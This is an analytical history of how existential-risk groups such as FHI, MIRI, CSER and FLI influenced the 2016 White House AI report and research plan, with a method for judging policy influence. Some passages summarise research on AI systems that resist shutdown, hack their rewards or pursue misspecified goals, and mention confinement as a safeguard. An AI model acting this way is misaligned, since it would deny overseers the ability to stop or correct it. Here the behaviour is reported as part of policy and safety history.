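# How existential-risk language reached government documents on AI before 2023

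## What counts as a route into a government text, and how can its effect be shown?

Between 2014 and 2022, officials and legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union began to mention superintelligence, artificial general intelligence and risks to human survival in their documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Until then, these expressions had circulated mainly among philosophers, science-fiction readers and a few small research organisations. Some of those organisations wanted governments to take up the subject, so they answered public consultations, gave evidence to parliamentary committees, sat on expert panels, lent staff to ministries and sometimes offered officials finished paragraphs. Each of these is a route, meaning a way for outside words or ideas to reach the people who draft an official text. It is usually easy to show that a route existed, but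 much harder to show that any words or ideas reached the drafters through it, or that the same words would not have appeared anyway.

### The vocabulary and the groups behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a terrible war from which the world recovered. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Officials sometimes call it "General AI". A superintelligence would greatly outperform humans in virtually every domain. Alignment, or value alignment, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

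Two of these terms also have looser senses. Ministers call a rise in energy prices an existential threat to an industry, and officials who want AI "aligned with our values" usually mean that products should respect rights and the law. A word search will therefore find passages that the literature on extinction did not influence.

Existential-risk groups are organisations that study such risks or try to reduce them. The oldest one relevant here is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Private donors have funded it, including the investor Peter Thiel in the early years and later Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

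The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), describes its funding. Until 2016 the Oxford Martin School supplied about 60 per cent, and the reinsurer Amlin and private donors a fifth each. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The institute closed in April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy declined to renew its staff's contracts.

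In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn provided early funding, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation later became a major funder. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. FLI started a research grant programme in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk.

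The youngest of the five is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which started around 2019 under the name Alpenglow. CLTR describes itself as an independent think tank in the heart of Whitehall that gives government "extra hands". Its founders had both worked in government. According to CSER, Angus Mercer was a policy adviser and speechwriter in the office of the international development secretary, and Sophie Dannreuther worked in seven government departments. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes largely Tallinn's money, had given CLTR over $2.8 million. Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years, and the Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* records a further $769,000.

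The groups share people as well as funding. CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants, as Sandberg records. Staff of FHI, CSER and CLTR jointly wrote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on British resilience to extreme risks. So even when a phrase clearly comes from these groups, it may be impossible to trace it to one of them.

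Much of their vocabulary reached a general readership through Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Bostrom argues, roughly, that a machine as able as human researchers could work on its own design, so it might move quickly from human-level to far greater ability. He also argues that high intelligence does not bring humane goals with it, and that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. He concludes that people would need a method of control before the first such machine existed, because they might get no second attempt.

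According to Sandberg, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* began in 2009 as a chapter on AI in a planned volume on existential risk, and the chapter outgrew the volume. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) circulated an early manuscript at a January 2011 conference where Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded DeepMind, spoke. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by Ough, credits FHI with the concept of existential risk, but FHI's own list of papers includes a Bostrom article on the subject from 2002, three years before the institute opened. The term "alignment" owes more to MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell than to Bostrom, who wrote of the "control problem". These differences in vocabulary sometimes help narrow down where a drafter might have picked up a term.

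### How an official text comes into being

A minister, the president's science office, a European commissioner, or a parliamentary committee choosing a subject for an inquiry first commissions the work. The commission fixes the scope and the deadline, and it can settle in advance whether the text will cover distant risks. A small team then takes charge of the draft, either a few civil servants for a government strategy or the committee's clerks for a parliamentary report. The clerks work under the chair's direction, often with a specialist adviser.

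The team gathers outside input in several ways. American agencies issue a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting anyone to comment in writing before the agency drafts a policy or report. Parliamentary committees call for written evidence and normally publish it with their report. Governments also appoint expert groups, and officials phone people they know.

The draft then goes through clearance, where many sentences are cut. In Whitehall, other departments with an interest must agree to the text. American agencies comment on one another's drafts, the European Commission's departments consult each other before the commissioners adopt a document, and members of a British select committee go through the chair's draft in private. Any of these readers can object to a phrase, and an unusual one is easily dropped if nobody insists on keeping it.

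| Stage | Routes that act here | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Advisers in post; groups that lobbied for the exercise | Terms of reference, the RFI notice or call for evidence |
| Drafting | Secondees, advisers, ready-written text from outside | Very little; now and then a leaked or consultation draft |
| Outside input | RFI comments, written evidence, expert groups, private meetings | Comments and evidence, lists of members, some minutes |
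| Clearance | Officials with outside ties in other departments | Almost nothing from governments; committee minutes of amendments put to a vote |
| Publication | None, unless a later edition follows | The final text, sometimes with acknowledgements or a summary of responses |

Advisers and secondees (staff temporarily lent to a government body by an outside employer) work alongside the drafter but leave almost nothing that outsiders can read. Written comments are well documented, but they compete with dozens or hundreds of others, and the drafter may see them only in a colleague's summary. Researchers who rely only on public documents will therefore tend to credit influence to written comments and overlook conversations.

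*Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes for researchers at CSER and similar centres, describes both written evidence to a public inquiry and direct advice to officials. For a House of Lords inquiry into AI, the CSER team found an open call online, wrote its submission in a shared document and assigned members to answer follow-up questions. Advice to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, came about by invitation, by proposal or through personal networks. For this work, the guide advises researchers to speak from a script rather than improvise. The Lords submission is publicly available, but what the researchers told the Cabinet Office survives only in officials' notes, if at all.

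Sandberg's history is similarly uneven. He reports that a British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, before the UN General Assembly, which anyone can check against the speech. He also reports that several junior researchers went on secondment to advise on technology policy, but gives no names, departments or documents that a reader could check.

### Testing for influence

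Distinctive wording is the natural place to start. After 2014, "superintelligence" on its own is weak evidence, because an official could have met the word in a bookshop or a newspaper, and Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter within weeks of its publication. An unusual combination, such as "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" in the British government's 2021 AI strategy, is better evidence, since few people outside the alignment literature would put those words together. Mistakes or peculiar examples that a document shares with an earlier text are stronger evidence still.

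The outside wording must also have reached the drafters before they wrote theirs. The government text's publication date is the wrong one to use because clearance can take months, so a paper that reached a ministry a week before the launch almost certainly came too late. Timing is much better evidence against a claim of influence than for one. The White House published its 2016 report on AI, which discusses superintelligence, after a public request for comment, but that sequence is equally consistent with a drafter having had the topic in mind from the start.

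Comparing a published draft with the final text shows which words the drafters added, kept, softened or removed. If a phrase is missing from a March draft but appears in the June text, whatever caused the change probably happened in between. This greatly narrows the list of possible causes, but in most cases too few drafts survive for this.

The same idea may also have come from another submission, a minister's reading, an earlier government report or an official who studied philosophy. No one can rule out every alternative, so the test is only that no other likely source exists. It is hardest to pass for ideas that were in fashion.

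The last test is whether a drafter confirms where the sentence came from. Such confirmation is the strongest evidence available, but memories fade, and a former official may be generous to a group that has since employed or befriended them. A statement written at the time, or one that goes against the speaker's interest, deserves more weight than a favorable letter that the group requested.

None of these tests measures how much the text changed. Sorting outcomes into five grades helps with that: copied wording, adopted idea, mention that sets the matter aside, removal or softening, and no trace.

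Suppose an invented charity sends one sentence to an invented Ministry of Harbours, which is writing a strategy on automated cranes: "Ministers should fund research into cranes that ignore a stop command." If the published strategy contains a promise to "fund research into cranes that ignore a stop command", the ministry has copied the wording. If it contains a promise of money for reliable emergency brakes, the ministry has adopted the idea. The ministry might instead mention the concern only to set it aside, noting that some respondents fear such cranes but that the danger is remote and the strategy will deal with dust and noise. Showing that the ministry removed or softened a passage requires an earlier draft, such as one from May that warns the cranes "could cost lives" where the September text has only "raise questions of control". If the strategy covers only dust and noise, the charity's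 sentence has had no visible effect on it.

In the same example, a draft of 10 February doesn't mention stop commands, the charity writes on 1 March, and the May draft contains the charity's sentence almost word for word. The distinctive wording, the order of events and the change between drafts all suggest that the sentence came from the charity's letter. But a crane drivers' union had sent in the identical sentence on 20 February, and the charity had borrowed it from the union. Only the drafter can now say whether the sentence came from the union's letter, the charity's or both.

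The example also shows why the grade and the cause must be judged separately. A group may claim credit for copied wording that came from somebody else. A dismissive mention can be firmly traced to a submission, since drafters seldom rebut a worry that nobody has raised with them, yet it gives the group the opposite of what it asked for. Where the grade is "no trace", the drafter may never have opened the letter, or may have accepted its argument and had the sentence cut during clearance.

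### Why claims of impact lean upward

An impact claim is an organisation's own statement that its work changed a policy or document. British universities have a financial reason to make such claims. The four UK higher-education funding bodies distribute around £2 billion a year using the results of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment of university research. In 2021, impact beyond academia made up a quarter of the overall result. Universities document this impact in short case studies that they choose and write themselves. Stevenson, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies*, counted over 6,000 of them and concluded that British research had significantly affected society. Universities don't submit case studies about advice that ministries ignored, so the collection was almost certain to support that conclusion.

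The official definition is also broad, covering any "effect on, change or benefit to" public policy, among many other things. Rios Rojas and colleagues say that indicators of policy impact range from gaining new skills to creating a new bill in Parliament. A centre can therefore truthfully report impact on a document without having changed its wording.

*Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study of CSER for the 2021 exercise, makes claims that vary widely in strength. It claims that CSER had a "significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI through two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group. The corroborating item is a copy of the advice, which shows that CSER sent it but not that the Commission used it. The university offers stronger evidence for a British Future Generations Bill, whose sponsor, Lord Bird, confirmed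 that the draft would not exist without the centre's work. This is close to a drafter's confirmation, although it comes from an ally whose campaign CSER advised. A third claim concerns *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers from FHI, CSER and elsewhere, and rests partly on footnotes in a House of Lords report and an American one. A footnote is good evidence that drafters had the work to hand, but weak evidence that it changed what they wrote.

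Charities answer to donors instead of assessors, with much the same result. When Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, introduced a $100,000 grant to CLTR, it noted that CLTR had worked directly with senior officials for several years. Such access is easier to demonstrate than a changed sentence in a government text, and fundraisers will naturally stress it. Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledge, among the disadvantages of policy work, that some advice is never used and that it can be hard to track impact or claim credit. Sandberg also warns that his history will be neither unbiased nor complete.

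Groups do not always overstate their influence. A group that drafts text for officials may understate its role in its published claims, because boasting could embarrass the minister and end the arrangement.

Officials could settle many of these questions but rarely do. British civil servants work anonymously by convention, and ministers answer for the text. Freedom-of-information law also lets governments withhold papers that would help. The American statute exempts internal deliberations, the British one has an exemption for the formulation of policy, and EU rules protect documents whose release would seriously undermine decision-making. Often there is no single author to name, because other officials, lawyers and departments change what the first official drafted. Former officials speak more freely, but usually years later, and they may want to protect their own reputations.

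## Did the 2016 White House request for public comment bring superintelligence into the report?

On 12 October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. A passage of about a page mentions the possible extinction of humanity and ends by advising that such fears should not drive policy. That summer the president's science office had invited the public to comment on AI, and FHI, MIRI, FLI and the CSER co-founder Huw Price had all replied.

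The request for comment, the replies and the report are all public, and comparing them gives little support to the idea that the groups' comments brought superintelligence into the report. Officials were already asking researchers about General AI in person, and the drafters named industry leaders as the people who had recently drawn attention to the danger.

### Five workshops and 161 comments

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced a series of workshops and a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI on 3 May 2016. The subcommittee had members from 20 departments and agencies and seven offices that serve the president, and its duties from the start included watching for technology milestones in AI. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris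 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser, was its executive secretary. The subcommittee wrote the report, and the National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology reviewed it.

OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the Federal Register on 27 June and invited responses of up to 2,000 words by 22 July. The third of its eleven topics was "the safety and control issues for AI". OSTP had therefore raised safety before anyone responded, but the notice does not mention superintelligence or General AI.

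The workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. Three were over before the notice appeared. The workshop on safety and control, co-hosted by Carnegie Mellon University, took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June, the day after the notice, so the written comments cannot have influenced its programme. One of the speakers was Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities had released that month. The paper describes five ways a learning machine can go wrong, using a cleaning robot as its running example.

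Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses on 6 September, in a short post that thanks the contributors but does not discuss their arguments. The comments had arrived early enough to affect the report, which came out 82 days after the deadline. The report refers to a Department of Transportation policy of 20 September, so its text was still changing about three weeks before publication.

*Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), OSTP's collection of the responses, opens with short comments, many from private citizens. One asked whether officials had seen *Terminator* and predicted that self-aware robots would work only for their own survival. Another warned that the law gives no protection against "super intelligence in hands of a few". The subject also came up in corporate comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, which reprints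 extracts from fourteen responses, includes one by Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Someone drafting the report could easily have read about superintelligence in the comments without opening one from an existential-risk group.

### What the existential-risk groups asked for

Nick Bostrom, writing for FHI, offered OSTP four research topics that he called "shovel ready":

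- Scalable oversight means keeping a learning system on course when people can check only a little of its work.
- Interruptibility means designing a system so that it has no incentive to resist being stopped. FHI had recently worked on this with Google DeepMind.
- Reward hacking happens when a system takes its objective too literally, for example by causing problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them.
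- Value learning means inferring what people want without asking them directly, even though people are not perfectly rational.

MIRI sent two comments. Andrew Critch, a researcher there, argued that people who work on computer security are trained to look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems, while machine-learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens. Critch accepted that this approach is useful at present, but he thought it was wrong for a superintelligent machine. He wanted a theory that would let researchers reason about such a machine before they ran it, even in a test.

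Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the danger was that machines "may pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals differ from the ones people intended, not that they would wake up and rebel as in Hollywood films. He asked for technical research on safety and control, and for incentives that would lead AI developers to cooperate rather than race. He also recommended against broad regulation.

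The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, wrote on its behalf. He used Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for a machine that achieves a goal as literally stated but defeats its purpose, as in the story of King Midas. He also argued that public money should fund safety research, because profitable AI systems pay for further AI research but safety research earns little. FLI named the research agendas it wanted funded, including its own, MIRI's and the one in *Concrete Problems*.

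Price, writing in a personal capacity, dealt with superintelligence most directly. He recalled that in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would be worth a million times the productive brainpower of the economist John Maynard Keynes. Good was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, because the machine might do enormous harm. Price did not claim to know when such a machine would arrive, but he asked for a standing body to monitor AI with an explicit focus on the long term.

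His submission is headed "Written evidence" and refers to "the Committee", which fits a British parliamentary inquiry better than an American request for information. He had probably adapted it from a text written for such an inquiry.

| Request | What the report contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| FHI: research on scalable oversight and reward hacking | Both, in a long quotation from *Concrete Problems* | Copied wording, but from that paper |
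| FHI: research on interruptibility and value learning | Neither term | No trace |
| MIRI (Critch): a "security mindset" in training | Advice that AI courses cover ethics, security, privacy and safety | Adopted idea at most |
| MIRI (Soares): no broad regulation | The same view, credited to the commenters in general | Adopted idea, which business groups shared |
| MIRI (Soares): cooperation to discourage races | Competition only as a possible cause of secrecy in laboratories | No trace |
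| FLI: more money for named safety agendas | A call for "investing in research on longer-term capabilities", with no sum or agenda | Adopted idea, in a weaker form |
| Price: a standing body for long-term issues | Monitoring by the existing subcommittee | No trace of the long-term body |

The report's quotation from *Concrete Problems* includes two of Bostrom's four topics under the names he used. But the drafters explain that several workshop speakers had referred to the paper and that its first author, Amodei, had spoken in Pittsburgh. He gave that talk more than three weeks before the comments closed. Google and its sister company X also recommended the paper in their own comments, so Bostrom's letter could at most have reinforced what officials had heard.

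The report recommends that the subcommittee monitor AI and update senior officials on milestones. This resembles the body Price wanted, but the idea of monitoring milestones did not come from his request, because the notice he was replying to had already given the subcommittee that task.

### What the sceptics wrote

Other respondents wanted the government to leave the subject alone. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business federation, argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the belief that machines can become sentient. This does not answer MIRI, since Soares had said that an AI with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without being conscious. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a stronger objection. He wrote that nobody had quantified the risk, so officials should not use alarming language that makes a speculative danger sound like a known one.

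Castro and New (2016) went further in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. They wanted policymakers to avoid "succumbing to widespread yet unfounded alarmist narratives" about AI, including that it threatens humanity's existence. They asked OSTP to help dispel such fears, which they thought could slow AI's progress and acceptance.

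The comments from two associations of AI researchers were more mixed. Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book". He thought successes on narrow problems, such as DeepMind's Go program, had misled people into thinking that machines had general ability. But he also called for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of some automated decisions.

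Sven Koenig replied for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. He thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come, and he blamed the media for giving space to "celebrity non-experts". He worried that exaggerated belief in AI could lead people to use it carelessly where it does not work, and that the disappointment could then turn the public against the whole field.

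The two sides agreed on policy more than their tone suggests. MIRI and the Chamber of Commerce both opposed broad regulation. Hagemann approvingly quoted FLI on the need to support safety research, and Smith, like Bostrom and Aguirre, wanted systems whose values match their users' values.

### The passage on General AI, sentence by sentence

The drafters first define General AI, a "notional future AI system", in the standard way. Price had supplied a similar definition, but such definitions were common. They then describe a "broad chasm" between General AI and Narrow AI, meaning systems for particular applications such as translation or image recognition, and note that attempts to cross it have made little headway. This passage is equally close to what the AAAI and ACM wrote and to what leading researchers told officials in the workshops and meetings, where they said they saw no clear path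 to General AI.

The drafters forecast that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". They attribute this to a consensus among private-sector experts, with which the Committee on Technology agreed, but cite no source for it. A footnote gives a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030, then only fourteen years away, to centuries away. The report's opening letter is firmer, calling it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence broadly within twenty years, or before 2036. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as the median expert's date, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, while forecasters on Metaculus gave October 2032 for the first general AI system.

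After the forecast, the drafters turn to the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*. Price had explained the same idea and traced it to Good, but without the phrases "intelligence explosion" or "singularity", both of which the drafters use. Koenig's comment for the ACM contains "technological singularity", but the word had been in newspapers and popular books for years. In a footnote, the drafters then withdraw much of the support for the idea, writing that explosive growth may not even be possible and that machine intelligence might keep improving gradually after passing the human level. The passage therefore counts as mention in order to set the matter aside.

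The drafters imagine computers in control of many critical systems and warn that this could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Extinction does not appear in Price's submission or in the passages that MIRI reprinted from its own staff, FHI and FLI, although the warning is the one a reader would most expect to have come from an existential-risk group. Price quotes only Turing's expectation that machines would at some stage take control, and the reprinted passages all deal with goals, oversight and research. Worried citizens did mention the end of humanity, as did the sceptics Castro and New, who raised the eradication of the human race in order to dismiss it.

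The report traces the scenario to science fiction and to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders". It does not mention academic work on existential risk at this point, and none of its footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The report then contrasts the frightening picture with a "more positive view", held by many researchers, of machines as helpers and teammates. It separately discusses people and machines working together, with examples from chess and cancer diagnosis, so the drafters hardly needed a commenter to suggest this view.

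The Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified. If that is true, officials do not need to settle that question. They can work on today's security, privacy and safety problems and build up the ability to deal with more extreme ones later.

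The question is therefore whether fixing today's failures is good preparation for much more capable machines. Smith thought it was, and wrote that losing control of AI is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". Critch thought that a superintelligent machine would find ways around constraints that had worked until then, and that trial and error would not be enough. Price objected that institutions always neglect long-term questions in favor of urgent ones unless someone is assigned to them. The drafters took Smith's side without discussing either objection.

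The report comes closest to what FHI, MIRI and FLI wanted when it says the government should also be "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". That counts as adopting their idea, though they were not the only ones to propose it. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, also asked for public funding so that researchers could work early on systems that understand their users' values. The report attaches no money to the idea, and none of its 23 recommendations repeats it. The closest recommendation asks for more basic and long-term AI research in general, and a companion plan for federal research spending covers the subject separately.

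The report never uses the terms "existential risk" or "value alignment". In five of the comments that MIRI reprinted, GoodAI, MIRI, OpenAI, AAAI and FLI wrote about aligning AI with values. The report's corresponding statement is that AI should remain "consistent with human values and aspirations".

The AAAI's comment comes closest to the report's own recommendations. Smith had asked for a discipline of AI safety engineering that would learn from older engineering fields. The report has a section titled "AI Safety Engineering", which uses aircraft, bridges and power plants as models, and recommendation 19 calls for "a mature field of AI safety engineering". But the drafters credit the Pittsburgh workshop, where the link with safety engineering was a common theme. They also left out Smith's request for funding and addressed the recommendation to professionals and their societies.

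### The footnotes

Bostrom's book is missing, but work by people from the existential-risk groups appears a few pages later in a discussion of how to forecast progress in AI.

The drafters cite a survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave General AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Price had cited the same survey, so his comment is a possible source. But he did not give those figures, so the drafters must have consulted the survey itself or another account of it. They left out its most alarming result, which was that respondents saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The White House used the survey only as an example of how to collect expert opinion, and called its predictions highly uncertain.

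Another footnote cites *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who reviewed 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 and found that most placed General AI about twenty years ahead. The drafters use this to warn that AI forecasts may be unreliable, not to endorse the groups' concerns. They also cite FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a meeting that brought experts together to predict the future of their field, though FLI called it the "AI Safety Conference". Another cited paper, on forecasting tournaments, has eight authors, including Robin Hanson, an economist affiliated with FHI.

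These citations show that the drafters knew of the groups' research, but they could have found it without the comments, because all of it was already in print and the Müller and Bostrom survey had been widely reported.

The report cites two comments by name, from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch, both about autonomous weapons. It also relies on the responses in discussing regulation and the lack of diversity in the AI workforce. Its passage on General AI cites no comments.

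### Musk, the press and the president

The industry leaders whose "pronouncements" the drafters mention are easy to identify. In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that October he compared work on it to summoning a demon. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and in January 2015 Bill Gates wrote that he too was concerned about superintelligence. Newspapers reported all of this well over a year before OSTP asked for comments.

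President Obama had also heard concerns about superintelligence. In a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes alongside the report, he mentioned conversations with "folks like Elon Musk who are concerned about the superintelligent machine". He thought General AI was a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, but he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show it was getting close.

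The report is remarkably similar to Obama's remarks. It says that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence and recommends watching for milestones. It also records that researchers were asked, at the workshops and in meetings, how the government could recognise that General AI was approaching, and their answers fill half a page. Nothing quoted from the groups' comments comes as close to the report's position as Obama's few sentences do. Perhaps his staff had briefed him from the draft, or perhaps the drafters knew his opinion and wrote accordingly.

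Two of the sceptical comments support this explanation. Smith complained that prominent people from outside the field had repeated Bostrom's ideas in the popular media over the past year, and Koenig made a similar complaint about celebrity non-experts. Both clearly believed that the press had already brought superintelligence to the government's attention.

The idea may still have come from the existential-risk groups. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in his tweet about nuclear weapons, and he had also funded FLI. The idea could have passed from Oxford to Musk, and from him to the newspapers and the Oval Office, without the request for information. Someone inside the government may also have introduced it, since the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had a seat on the subcommittee and Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI, then ran its research agency.

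### Ed Felten's view

As co-chair of the subcommittee, Felten was in a good position to shape the passage. In January 2018, a year after leaving the White House, he began a series of posts on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker in which he called himself a singularity sceptic. He argued that the growth of machine intelligence could not become infinite, and that a machine's ability to improve itself would not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

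This is close to the footnote in the report that doubts explosive growth and proposes gradual improvement instead, so it is plausible that Felten wrote the footnote, or at least that he was happy with it. But his posts are about the theory, not the drafting, and he published them fifteen months after the report. Such scepticism was also common among computer scientists, so another member of the subcommittee could have written it. If Felten already held these views in 2016, they would explain the passage's cautious tone better than any of the comments do, but not why the subject is there at all, since a sceptic who was free to choose could have left it out.

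### Did the groups lose?

MIRI called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI "reasonable", and it singled out the line about research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI did so even though the report said that superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", which on its own might suggest that the Chamber of Commerce had won the argument.

MIRI had little reason to be disappointed, because it had never asked for the policies that the White House declined to adopt. Soares had advised against broad regulation because experts disagreed deeply about the future of AI and the technology could save lives in the near term. The drafters reached the same position and described it as the general consensus of the commenters. Their evidence was a longer post by Felten and Lyons, so the report relied on the co-chair's own summary of the comments for what commenters wanted.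 That summary matches the positions of the business groups, the think tanks and MIRI.

The sceptics did not get everything they wanted. Castro and New had asked OSTP to dispel talk of human extinction, and Hagemann had warned officials against alarming language. The White House still used the word "extinct" and conceded that the possibility deserved some attention.

Price had the most reason to be disappointed. He had warned against "putting off the issue to another decade or generation" because other matters seemed more pressing. To prevent this, he had proposed a body with an explicit long-term purpose. The drafters instead gave the monitoring work to a subcommittee that was also responsible for drones, self-driving cars and the training of federal employees. Their main argument, that working on present risks is the best preparation for distant ones, is very close to the reasoning he had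 warned about.

MIRI praised the report but did not claim to have caused the passage on General AI. The only specific success it noted was a citation of what it called "the MIRI paper" on famous AI predictions. Two of the paper's three authors, Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were at FHI when they wrote it.

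## Did officials with ties to existential-risk groups change American documents?

In October 2016 the White House published its report on the future of AI together with *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's plan for federal research. The same 161 public comments were available for both, but the two documents treat long-term risk differently. The report raises superintelligence mainly to advise that it should have little effect on current policy. The plan, in a subsection called "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", calls for research to keep self-modifying machines safe. Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan, had worked at FHI.

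Unlike a letter-writer, an official with that background can put a sentence into a draft, or keep it there when another department wants it removed. No participant's account of the drafting settles whether Matheny did either, so the case that he did depends on the text, the timing and the list of people involved.

### The safety passage

The subsection is two sentences long. The drafters begin by supposing that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. They then call for research on four safeguards:

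- Self-monitoring architectures would check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals.
- Confinement strategies would prevent the release of a system while people are still evaluating it.
- Value learning would let a system infer what its users want.
- Value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification" would keep a system's values intact, with mathematical certainty, while it rewrites other parts of itself.

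Nick Bostrom had recommended value learning to the White House science office (OSTP) that July as one of his four topics, and the companion report does not mention value learning. The last item closely resembles work that MIRI had been publishing since about 2013 on how a machine could redesign itself while provably keeping its goals. Few researchers outside the existential-risk groups were working on that problem in 2016. Whoever wrote the passage had read the groups' literature or a summary of it. No known source has the same sentences, so the grade is "adopted idea" rather than "copied wording".

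| Subject | White House report | Research plan |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of General AI | At least decades away, by expert consensus | Decades away in most researchers' view, though "there is no general consensus" |
| Self-improving machines | A speculative scenario, which a footnote partly withdraws | A possible development that calls for safety research |
| Value learning | Absent | One of four research needs |
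| Human extinction | The worst outcome of the speculative scenario | Absent from the safety chapter |
| Work by existential-risk groups | Cited on how to forecast AI | Cited on safety and ethics |

The difference between the two documents may partly reflect their purposes. Officials writing a policy report have to say what the government will do about a risk, and a president's staff will worry about how the answer sounds. A research plan is largely a list of unsolved problems, and adding one more doesn't commit anyone to act. The planners attached no money to the four safeguards, and their two formal recommendations concern the coordination of research spending and the supply of trained researchers. They also wanted the government to pursue general-purpose AI as a long-term research goal, so the safety passage was not an argument against building it.

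The safety chapter also lists four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. One is "goal misspecification", meaning that human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goals may differ from the intended ones. Nate Soares of MIRI had made nearly the same point in his comment to OSTP. But a footnote to the list cites a Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems from March 2015, sixteen months before Soares wrote. Engineers had complained for decades that computers do what people tell them rather than what people mean, and the Pentagon had practical reasons to worry about this in drones.

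### The footnotes

In the chapter on ethics, the planners quote three lines that they credit to FLI's open letter of January 2015. The lines come from *Research Priorities*, a longer document that accompanied the letter, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of FHI and Max Tegmark of FLI. *Research Priorities* covers long-term questions about very capable machines, but the planners chose a passage on the ethics of ordinary applications, about deciding "what good behavior means in each application domain".

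The more revealing footnote supports a call for more investment in AI safety. It cites four works: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; the same research-priorities document; a work by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, both past presidents of the main American association of AI researchers; and *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala, who was associated with MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The survey groups proposals into actions by society, outside constraints on a machine (including confinement) and safe internal design. It is therefore a plausible source for much of the passage on long-term safety.

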